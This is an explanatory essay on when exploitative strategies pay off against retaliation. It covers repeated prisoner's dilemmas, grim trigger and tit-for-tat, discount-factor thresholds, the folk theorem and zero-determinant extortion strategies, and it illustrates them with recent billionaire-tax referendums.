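# When agents adopt profitable exploitative strategies and others can retaliate

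## The question and the basic terms

People, companies and states can often gain by taking from others, for example by breaking a bargain after the other side has delivered, extorting a payment, or seizing property. Game theorists have studied since 1950 how much of this exploitation persists when the losers can retaliate, and researchers now study the same question in AI agents. An exploitative strategy raises a player's own payoff by lowering others' payoffs below what mutual cooperation would give them. Retaliation is any response, by the victim or someone else, that makes the exploiter worse off.

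In a democracy, a majority of voters could gain at once by taking the wealth of a rich minority, yet it usually does not. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Around 250 people would have paid it, according to Dolan and Iyer in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*, and supporters expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). A year earlier, 78.3% of Swiss voters had rejected a 50% tax on very large inheritances after wealthy entrepreneurs threatened to leave, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Reject Millionaire Inheritance Tax Fearing Exodus of Rich* (2025). Wealth Professional's *In a haven for the ultra‑rich, voters reject a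 50% inheritance tax* estimates that the tax would have affected about 2,500 people, or 0.03% of the population. Expropriation is taking property without agreed payment, and it is total only if everything is taken, so both proposals were partial expropriations at most. Total expropriation of a minority is rarer still. Guive points out in *The case for AI property rights* that forty-nine American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion, but they have not.

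In the nineteenth century hardly anyone expected this restraint. Conservatives feared universal suffrage, and socialists welcomed it, because both expected a poor majority to vote to tax the rich and share out the proceeds. Shapiro (2002), in *Why the poor don't soak the rich*, calls this the redistributive thesis and finds that history has refuted it, since extensions of the vote show no detectable link with redistribution towards the poor. The thesis does hold in a simple enough model. Roemer (1998), in *Why the poor do not expropriate the rich*, considers two parties, one for poor voters and one for rich voters, that compete only over a tax rate. If taxes do not change how anyone behaves, the party of the poor proposes a rate of 100%.

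The proposed tax changed behaviour in California before the vote, as several billionaires left the state. A Stanford University study reported by CBS News estimated that their departure had put about $540 billion, 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, out of reach, and that the tax might raise only about $30 billion. By the definition above, their departure is retaliation whatever their motive, because it leaves the would-be taxers with less. The Nobel laureate economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz still supported the tax and pointed out that venture funding in California had risen since the proposal. In an open letter, they and their co-signatories also disputed who was exploiting whom. They put the California income tax that billionaires paid between 2019 and 2025 at 1.6% of their gain in wealth, and on that view the billionaires had stopped cooperating first.

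This topic combines two questions. The first is whether exploitation is profitable once others have responded. The second is whether agents adopt it, meaning they actually play it, when it is profitable. If the Stanford estimate is right, and the billionaires who left also take their future income tax with them, Californians may have turned down a bad deal. If the supporters' estimate is right, they passed up $100 billion. The vote count is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the deal would have been profitable.

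### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model for the first question is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation. In the story that gave the game its name, a prosecutor offers two prisoners in separate cells the same deal. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In the general game, each of two players chooses to cooperate, which corresponds to staying silent, or to defect, which corresponds to confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the common values for the four payoffs. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, 5, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, 0. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, 3. If both defect, each gets the punishment payoff, 1, although neither player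 is punishing the other.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

A best reply is the strategy that earns an agent the most, given what the others play. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the best reply whatever the other player does, and two players who each reason this way earn 1 apiece when they could have earned 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. As this game shows, a Nash equilibrium can be worse for every player than another available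 outcome. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn the players less than steady cooperation, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 a round.

Flood and Dresher doubted that real players would settle on the equilibrium. A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts that in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play such a game one hundred times in a row. The two often cooperated. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, remarked that playing a hundred rounds with the same person is a different game from playing one, and the theory of retaliation starts from that remark.

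### Repetition, tit-for-tat and grim trigger

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game over many rounds and can base their moves on earlier ones, so other players may punish a defection in later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much future rounds count. It can represent either the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's or the chance that there is a next round, and the arithmetic is the same for both. If δ is 0.9, a reward of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. Unbroken cooperation that yields 3 in every round, starting now, is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. If δ is 0.5, it is worth only 6. A higher δ is one explanation for why people tip better in a restaurant they expect to visit again.

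Two simple strategies illustrate the threat of future loss. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round. If each plays against someone who always defects, both cooperate in round one and earn 0 while the defector earns 5. From round two on, tit-for-tat defects because it copies the previous move, grim trigger defects because the other player has already defected, and every player earns 1 per round. Because both strategies make the same moves against this opponent, an observer could not tell them apart after five rounds.

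Tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond differently to a player who defects in round one and then goes back to cooperating. Tit-for-tat defects in round two and cooperates again from round three, while grim trigger defects in every round from round two onward.

| Pairing over five rounds | Defector's moves | Other's moves | Defector's total | Other's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector and tit-for-tat | D D D D D | C D D D D | 9 | 4 |
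| Constant defector and grim trigger | D D D D D | C D D D D | 9 | 4 |
| One-time defector and tit-for-tat | D C C C C | C D C C C | 14 | 14 |
| One-time defector and grim trigger | D C C C C | C D D D D | 5 | 20 |

Whether constant defection is profitable depends on the opponent. Over five rounds, mutual cooperation gives each player 15 points. A constant defector beats tit-for-tat by 9 to 4 but scores 6 points fewer than if it had cooperated, so a player can outscore its opponent without profiting from exploitation. Against an unconditional cooperator, constant defection scores 25 points.

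The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this point famous, partly by accident. In the early 1980s he invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a second tournament whose sixty-three entrants all knew the first results. Many readers took it for the best possible strategy. Some twenty years later, organisers restaged the contest under much the same rules but with different competitors, and tit-for-tat came fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

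A known ending weakens retaliation. If both players know that round five is the last, a player facing tit-for-tat does best to cooperate four times and then defect, for a total of 17, because the other player has no later round in which to retaliate. Game theorists call this the last-round effect. Two players who both foresee it will expect defection in round five whatever happens in round four, so they have no reason to cooperate in round four either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start. People mostly do not reason that far. In long games with a fixed end, they play much as they do in games without one until the final few rounds.

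### Ways of hitting back

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger retaliate by reciprocal defection, which means they stop cooperating with a player who has defected. If that player keeps defecting, defecting back earns 1 a round and cooperating would earn 0, so retaliating involves no sacrifice and the threat is easy to believe.

Costly punishment is a separate act in which a player pays to reduce another's payoff. Suppose the victim of a defection can spend 1 to take 3 from the defector. The defector's payoff then falls from 5 to 2, less than cooperation would have brought, and the victim's falls from 0 to −1. *When Punishment Pays* models the decisions to cooperate and to punish separately, so a player can do either without the other. It shows that punishing can be self-interested when the same players meet repeatedly, because the target's later cooperation may cover the cost. People also punish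 when it leaves them worse off. In the experiments that *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reviews, group members frequently pay to cut one another's earnings after learning what each has contributed to a common pot. In one design, about 2 units bought a 10% cut in the target's profit for that period.

Costly punishment differs from reciprocal defection in more than severity. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, added a punishment option to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation when their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well did not make the switch more likely. In some circumstances, punishment made the punished player more likely to defect and punish back.

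In multilateral retaliation, third parties punish the exploiter, which matters most when the victim is weak or far away. The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century, who had to entrust goods to agents overseas. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argues that the merchants formed a coalition that shared news of agents' conduct, so an agent who cheated one merchant lost his reputation with the others. Refusing to hire a known cheat was in each merchant's own interest, because an agent with a bad reputation has little future business to lose and so needs higher pay to stay honest. The mechanism is sound in theory, but the history is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that none of the cited cases shows that a coalition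 existed. They found that traders used the courts, alongside a smaller network of trusted associates.

### Why a profitable strategy may go unused

An agent may pass up a seemingly profitable exploitative strategy for any of four reasons, which are hard for an outside observer to tell apart.

An agent may never find a profitable exploitative strategy. A player who only ever cooperates cannot distinguish an unconditional cooperator from tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because all three cooperate back. The player has to defect to find the unconditional cooperators, and defecting loses points if the opponent turns out to be grim trigger. In the five-round totals above, constant defection earns 25 from an unconditional cooperator and 9 from grim trigger, while steady cooperation earns 15 from either. Against a mix of these two opponents, constant defection therefore earns more on average only if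 more than three in eight are unconditional cooperators. Adaptive Pavlov, the program that won the restaged tournament, played tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, and so gave up any chance of exploiting unconditional cooperators. Its designer had correctly guessed that few would enter.

Or the strategy may stop being profitable once others respond. Roemer's 100% tax is profitable only if the rich stay and keep earning. Strictly speaking, such a strategy was never profitable, and an agent who doesn't adopt it has answered the first question correctly.

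The agent may also care about more than its payoff. Many people, for example, would not rob a neighbour who could not retaliate. In Roemer's model, the result changes once the parties compete over religion as well as tax, since a poor voter may then prefer the party of the rich for religious reasons. Shapiro doubts that poor voters compare themselves with the wealthy when they judge what is fair.

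The last possibility is that the agent misjudges the response. Californians had to choose between forecasts of $100 billion and $30 billion with no way to test either. According to Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires*, early polls showed modest support for the tax, but opinion soured as opponents, who raised more than ten times as much as supporters, filled screens and mailboxes with advertisements about the harm it would do to ordinary people. A threat that voters overestimate deters them as well as a real one does and takes fewer resources to make. An agent can also underestimate the response and adopt an exploitative strategy that loses it money.

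### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that constant defection earns less than cooperation against grim trigger when the discount factor δ is high enough, but it cannot establish whether an actual opponent plays grim trigger.

Experiments can isolate causes because the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest constant, but this takes more care than it seems. Groups that can punish often cooperate more than groups that cannot, and many researchers concluded that punishment makes cheats cooperate. *Punishment* calls this conclusion premature. In some of those studies, a punished player who contributed more in the next round may only have been matching the rest of the group's higher contributions.

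Records of real decisions involve higher stakes than any laboratory can offer, but they reflect several causes acting at once. The California vote combined departures, threats of more, a lopsided advertising campaign and a split among Democrats. General reluctance to tax the rich explains little of the result, since the same electorate extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, although it also banned future taxes on financial assets. Both retaliation and money in politics could explain the result.

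Researchers can rerun a simulation with AI agents hundreds of times, changing one detail, which is impossible with a real event such as a referendum. The results show how a particular system behaves under particular instructions and payoffs. A newer model may behave differently, and so may the same model if researchers tell it which round is the last.

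## Theory: when retaliation makes exploitation unprofitable

Defecting against grim trigger earns a higher payoff for one round and then permanently ends cooperation. Whether this is profitable depends on the discount factor and the four payoffs, called temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and sucker (S). In the running example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

### The critical discount factor

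A player who always cooperates with grim trigger earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns T once. From then on grim trigger defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and the player earns P a round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Grim trigger therefore deters defection when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the running example, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. If δ is 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the threat doesn't deter defection. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change this, because a player who has cooperated so far faces the same choice each round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that grim trigger is the strongest possible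 punishment for defection. Below 0.5, therefore, no threat to withdraw cooperation can keep both players cooperating in every round.

Tit-for-tat deters only more patient opponents, because a player can defect once and then return to cooperating. That player earns T, then S while tit-for-tat retaliates, then R again. Steady cooperation would have earned R in both rounds, so a single defection is unprofitable when R + δR ≥ T + δS. That gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3. Suppose δ is 0.6. Against either strategy, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 and constant defection 6.5. But a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat earns 5, 0, 5, 0, and so on, which is worth about 7.8. At that discount factor, tit-for-tat deters constant defection but leaves occasional defection profitable.

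### Defections that go unnoticed

These thresholds assume that every defection comes to light. Suppose instead that the other player notices each defection with probability q and then defects for ever, while an unnoticed defection has no consequences. Defecting gains T − R, or 2, at once. If the other player notices, the defector loses R − P, also 2, in every later round, and at δ = 0.9 those losses are worth 18. Defection is unprofitable if 2 is no more than 18q, so q has to be at least 1/9. The general condition is

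q ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ)/(δ(R − P)).

For defection to be unprofitable, the other player has to notice one defection in three at δ = 0.75 and every defection at δ = 0.5. Defecting repeatedly is no more profitable than defecting once, because after each unnoticed defection the defector faces the same choice again.

A detection rate of one in nine deters defection only because the punishment lasts forever and each defection gains little. If T were 21, the gain from defecting would be 18, and deterrence at δ = 0.9 would require certain detection. If T were above 21, losing the other player's cooperation would not deter a defector even under perfect monitoring, and someone would have to impose a further penalty through costly punishment. Expropriation can offer gains this large, since the exploiter may take more in one round than years of cooperation would have brought.

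In a large group, the victims may know that someone defected but not who, so they can punish only everybody or nobody. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of this problem and emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on what information people have and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A coalition that shares news of cheats, like the one Greif attributes to the Maghribi traders, would raise q.

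### Mistakes and forgiveness

Players can also defect by accident. Two grim-trigger players cooperate only until the first mistake. If each move has a 1% chance of error, they have about a 13% chance of still cooperating after a hundred rounds, and once cooperation ends they earn little more than 1 a round. Tit-for-tat fares better. After one mistaken defection, the players take turns retaliating until a second mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In a long enough game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two such players average (R + P + S + T)/4, or 2.25 a round, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin. This holds for any error rate below one half, however small.

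The usual remedy is to let some defections pass. Generous tit-for-tat, which Molander analysed in 1985, cooperates after a defection with a fixed probability. That probability can't be very high, or defecting becomes profitable again. A very patient player who defects once gains 2, then loses R − S, or 3, in the next round unless the generous player forgives the defection. If the generous player forgives more than a third of defections, the expected loss falls below 2. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it quotes from Molander gives one third.) At δ = 0.9, the discounted loss from retaliation is only 2.7, and the limit falls to about 26%.

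More forgiving strategies have done well in practice. In a tournament where each move had a 10% chance of being changed, tit-for-tat came sixth of twenty-one. It finished behind tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and two versions of Downing. Downing estimates how responsive its opponent is, and had done badly in Axelrod's error-free tournaments.

### The folk theorem

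Threats of retaliation can support steady cooperation and many other patterns of play. This general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because either player can guarantee 1 by defecting, and the other can prevent anything higher by defecting too. The theorem applies to any combination of average payoffs per round that some mixture of outcomes could produce and that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields those averages.

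James Friedman showed in 1971 that patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the single game. They threaten to play that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result to every outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, using only threats that players would carry out. The proof covers all two-player games and most larger ones. The extension adds nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, a case that Manea (2016) singles out in *Repeated Games*, because mutual defection already gives both players their minimax payoff.

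For the running payoffs, the theorem allows steady cooperation, but permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, because neither player gains by cooperating alone. Some very unequal arrangements can be equilibria too. Suppose that player A defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones while player B always cooperates, and that both defect forever if either departs from this pattern. A averages about 4 a round and B about 1.5. B would do best to defect in an even round, when A is cooperating, but at δ = 0.9 that is worth 14, while keeping to the pattern is worth about 15.8. B therefore accepts half of what mutual cooperation would bring because A would retaliate. The threat of permanent defection can thus enforce exploitation as well as make it unprofitable, depending on the equilibrium, and extortion strategies build on a similar weakness.

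The folk theorem identifies which patterns could last if players expected them, but it doesn't predict which one they will adopt. Economists have complained about this for decades, and Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Jean Tirole's description of the many equilibria as "an embarrassment of riches". Economists often respond by assuming that players will settle on an equilibrium that is good for all of them, but the theorem doesn't justify that assumption.

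### Credible punishment

A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats nobody would carry out, because it only requires strategies to be best replies to each other as the game actually unfolds. In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which rules out such equilibria. It requires strategies to remain best replies after every possible history, including those in which someone has defected. A pair of grim-trigger players passes this test when δ is at least 0.5, because once both are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

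Tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate is generally not credible. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. If the victim retaliates, the victim earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26.3 at δ = 0.9. Overlooking the defection would be worth 30. Tit-for-tat deters defection only if players are patient enough that δ is at least 2/3, but when δ is above 2/3, the victim does better by overlooking a defection than by retaliating. At exactly 2/3, the two choices are worth the same.

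A self-interested victim needs a further incentive to punish when punishing lowers its own payoff. In the earlier example, the victim of a defection could give up 1 to take 3 from the defector, but would have no reason to in a single game. Now suppose both players expect cooperation to resume if the victim punishes and permanent defection to follow otherwise. At δ = 0.9, punishing is worth −1 + 27, or 26, while not punishing is worth 9. The victim therefore punishes, and the defector ends up with 29, one less than it would have got by cooperating.

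These incentives can fail when punishing hurts the punisher more than the target. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, the punisher loses 2 in each round it holds an offender's payoff to 0. It must therefore expect a worse punishment for refusing, whoever inflicts that punishment must expect a still worse one for refusing, and each step requires more patient players than the last. If players discount the future at all, this chain of threats fails, because adding more rounds to a punishment eventually makes it almost no worse.

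Dilip Abreu found a simpler arrangement, which game theorists call a penal code. Each player's punishment is the equilibrium that is worst for that player, and everyone switches to it when that player deviates, whatever happened before. A player who fails to help punish becomes the next to be punished. Fudenberg and Maskin use a version in which two players keep each other's payoffs low for a set number of rounds and then go back to cooperating. Any deviation restarts the count, so the quickest way back to cooperation is to complete the punishment. With three or more players, their version rewards the punishers afterwards with slightly higher payoffs. This is impossible if everyone's payoffs are always identical, because rewarding a punisher would also reward the offender.

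Players may agree to abandon even a subgame-perfect punishment. Under grim trigger, each player earns 1 a round after a defection, but they could agree to resume cooperating and earn 3. If both expect to do this, the threat of punishment does not deter defection. Theorists therefore look for renegotiation-proof punishments, which the players would not agree to abandon.

Compensation can achieve this. Suppose a defector must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, after which both cooperate again. If the defector refuses, the penance starts over. The victim earns 5 in the penance round, so has no reason to waive it. At δ = 0.9, accepting the penance is worth 27 to the defector, and delaying it by a round is worth 25.3. Defecting initially is worth 29.3, less than the 30 from cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) ran six versions of the game in *The Evolution of Cooperation in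 Infinitely Repeated Games*. Mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in five of them, and in all five it was also renegotiation-proof by most definitions. The possibility of renegotiation is therefore a better objection to grim trigger than to cooperation.

### A known last round

All these threats require future rounds in which players can carry them out. If players know which round is the last, they defect in it because no one can punish them afterward. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first round. Defecting in every round is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, however long the game and however patient the players.

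Backward induction can start from a known upper limit on the number of rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who can't make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years. He and his customer therefore know they will have fewer than a trillion dealings, and by strict backward induction they should cheat each other today. Models of indefinite repetition avoid this by assuming that there is always some chance of another round. *Reputation and Repeated Games* defends this idealisation by arguing that few economies have a known end date.

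Backward induction is fragile because it requires so much certainty. Each player must be sure that the other reasons this way, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on, even after a long run of cooperation that such reasoning rules out. A small doubt can be enough to restore cooperation. Suppose each player thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is committed to grim trigger, even in the last round. With n rounds left and no discounting, a player who defects can get at most 5 + (n − 1). A player who follows grim trigger gets 3n if the other is committed to it and at worst n − 1 otherwise. With about fifty or more rounds left, following grim trigger has the higher guaranteed average. In a game of a thousand rounds, two entirely selfish players can therefore cooperate in equilibrium for at least the first 950.

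This calculation applies a proof by Fudenberg and Maskin to the running payoffs. They also show that the result depends on what kind of irrationality the players suspect. Varying the kind can produce the whole range of outcomes in the folk theorem, even when the probability of irrationality is arbitrarily small. Doubt about the other player therefore prevents the unravelling but brings back the problem of too many equilibria.

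### What players expect of each other

Which equilibrium players reach depends partly on what they expect of each other. For example, a player may have to choose between grim trigger and permanent defection without knowing which the other player has chosen. At δ = 0.75, receiving 1 every round forever is worth 4, and the totals are as follows.

| Your strategy | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
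|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 12 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 8 | 4 |

If the other player uses grim trigger, a player earns 4 more by also using it than by always defecting. If the other player always defects, grim trigger earns 1 less, because it cooperates in the first round. Let p be the probability that the other player uses grim trigger. Grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting when 4p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 0.2. A player who thinks this probability is below 20% does better by defecting from the start, even though δ is well above the 0.5 needed for grim trigger to deter defection.

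The required belief falls quickly as players give more weight to future payoffs. It is 100% at δ = 0.5, 50% at δ = 0.6 and about 6% at δ = 0.9. It also depends on the sucker's payoff, which has no effect on the 0.5 threshold. If S were −7 instead of 0, cooperating with a defector would lower a player's payoff by 8, and at δ = 0.75 the required belief would rise from 20% to 67%. Cooperation can therefore be much riskier in one situation than in another, even when retaliation deters equally well in both.

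Some economists use this risk to predict which equilibrium players will choose. Cooperation is risk-dominant if grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or permanent defection, which here requires a δ of at least 0.6. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) uses a set of axioms to derive a critical discount factor above the standard one. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) reaches the same value by comparing cooperation with the safety of permanent defection. Laboratory experiments have tested both the standard threshold and the higher one, and neither fully accounts for how often people cooperate.

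The 20% figure is also the tipping point in a population whose members meet at random and gradually adopt whatever strategy earns more. If more than 20% play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat spreads, while below 20% defection spreads. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives such a tipping point and finds that heavier penalties on defectors lower it with sharply diminishing returns. In the running example, a fine of 1 for defecting against a cooperator lowers it from 20% to about 17%, a fine of 5 lowers it to 10%, and a fine of 15 lowers it to 5%. No fine brings it to zero, so a population in which everyone defects will keep defecting unless enough people change strategy together.

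A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, so comparing only two is a large simplification. Players may also be able to talk before they choose. Andres (2024) models that case in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* and obtains another critical discount factor, which gives different predictions about when players will cooperate.

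## Theory: extortion strategies that profit from the other side's best reply

The folk theorem allows very unequal outcomes, but they last only if both players expect them to. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unequal division without any shared expectation. The opponent only has to keep adjusting its play to earn more. The opponent ends up cooperating in every round, while the other player defects in some.

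An extortion strategy ensures that its player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain. This multiple is called the extortion factor. With a factor of 3 and a mutual-defection payoff of 1, the extortioner averages 2.5 points when the opponent averages 1.5.

### Memory-one strategies

Extortion strategies are memory-one strategies, which base each move only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round: both players cooperated, only this player did, only the opponent did, or both defected. In that order, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0) and constant defection is (0, 0, 0, 0). Win-stay, lose-shift, which is also well known, is (1, 0, 0, 1). It repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0.

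Press and Dyson prove that a short memory is not a handicap in a contest between two players. If one player reacts only to the last round, an opponent with a longer memory gets exactly the score that some memory-one strategy would have got. The extortioner's behaviour doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so remembering them helps the opponent no more than a random number generator would.

### How one player can link both payoffs

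Press and Dyson's argument has four steps.

1. Two memory-one strategies together determine the probability of moving from any outcome to any other. Over a long game, each of the four outcomes therefore takes up a predictable share of the rounds.
2. A player's average payoff is the sum of the four possible payoffs, weighted by these shares. Apart from a scaling factor, any such weighted sum equals a determinant, which is a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers. Here the grid is four by four, and the four payoffs fill its last column.
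3. One of the other columns depends only on the first player's strategy. If that player's probabilities are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the column is (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄).
4. A determinant is zero if one column is a multiple of another. The first player therefore chooses a combination of the two payoffs, puts it in the last column, and sets the four probabilities so that the two columns match. That combination then averages zero whatever the opponent does.

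Strategies built this way are called zero-determinant strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a proof without determinants in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. The proof is easier to follow with an example. Press and Dyson's strategy with an extortion factor of 3 is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). In the table below, a player's gain is its payoff minus 1.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain | Opponent's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × opponent's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
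|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After cooperating, the extortioner switches to defection with probability 4/26 if the opponent also cooperated and 13/26 if the opponent defected. After defecting, the extortioner switches to cooperation with probability 7/26 if the opponent cooperated and never if the opponent defected. The fourth column lists these probabilities multiplied by 26, with a minus sign for switches to defection. The number of switches in each direction can differ by at most one, so the fourth column must average zero over a long game, even though the opponent can change how often each row occurs. This means that the extortioner's average gain is three times the opponent's.

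Other zero-determinant strategies, called equalizers, fix the opponent's average payoff at a chosen level between 1 and 3, though no player can fix its own. Press recounts in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, that he found equalizers by accident. His search program kept crashing because it was built on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak say in the same discussion that they already knew of equalizers, but not of the much larger family that includes extortion.

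### Giving in to extortion

If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and resumes with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. Its average payoff is 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The opponent earns 3 in 7/11 of rounds and nothing in the rest, so it averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, which match the three-to-one ratio that the strategy enforces.

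| Opponent's strategy | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Toss a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation is the opponent's best reply. To average more than 1.91, the opponent would also have to raise the extortioner's average above 3.73. No sequence of moves can do both, because once one player averages more than 3, each further point for that player lowers the other's maximum average by 1.5. Exploitation is profitable against this opponent because the extortioner earns more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

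Against an opponent who always cooperates, a higher extortion factor earns the extortioner more, but with diminishing returns. With a factor of 1, which tit-for-tat and some other strategies have, each player gets 3. With a factor of 5, the extortioner gets 3.94 and the opponent gets 1.59. As the factor grows without limit, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33 and the opponent's falls towards 1, where the opponent has no reason to cooperate.

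An opponent can reach its best reply through small changes, without working it out in advance. Press and Dyson simulated a player who repeatedly made small changes to its strategy that raised its own score. Against an extortion factor of 5, the player's score reached its maximum of 1.59 in all ten runs they show and in many more. They conjectured that this always happens. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, credit Chen and Zinger with a proof for a subset of games and extend it to players who discount the future. Their proof requires T + S to exceed 2P, which holds for the running payoffs, where T + S is 5 and 2P is 2.

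Extortion, like ordinary retaliation, depends on future rounds, so discounting limits which extortion strategies are possible. Under Miyagawa and colleagues' conditions, the extortioner must defect in the first round, and an extortion factor of 3 requires a δ of at least 9/13, or about 0.69. Larger factors allow a lower δ, but it must stay above 0.5, the threshold at which grim trigger begins to deter defection. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, derive a threshold for equalizers that is also 0.5 with these payoffs.

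### Refusing

An opponent who always defects reduces both players' payoffs to 1 point a round. The opponent loses 0.91 points a round by refusing, and the extortioner loses 2.73. The ratio of the extortioner's loss to the opponent's always equals the extortion factor, so the more an extortioner demands, the more it loses for each point the opponent gives up. With a factor of 3, the ratio is the same as in the costly punishment described earlier, in which a victim gave up 1 point to take 3 from a defector.

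The opponent therefore loses little by carrying out a threat to refuse, but refusal isn't a best reply. Against a strategy that never changes, refusing loses the opponent 0.91 a round and gains nothing in return. It can benefit the opponent only if it makes the extortioner change strategy. Press and Dyson compare this situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They say that a player who reasons about whether the other might change strategy has a theory of mind.

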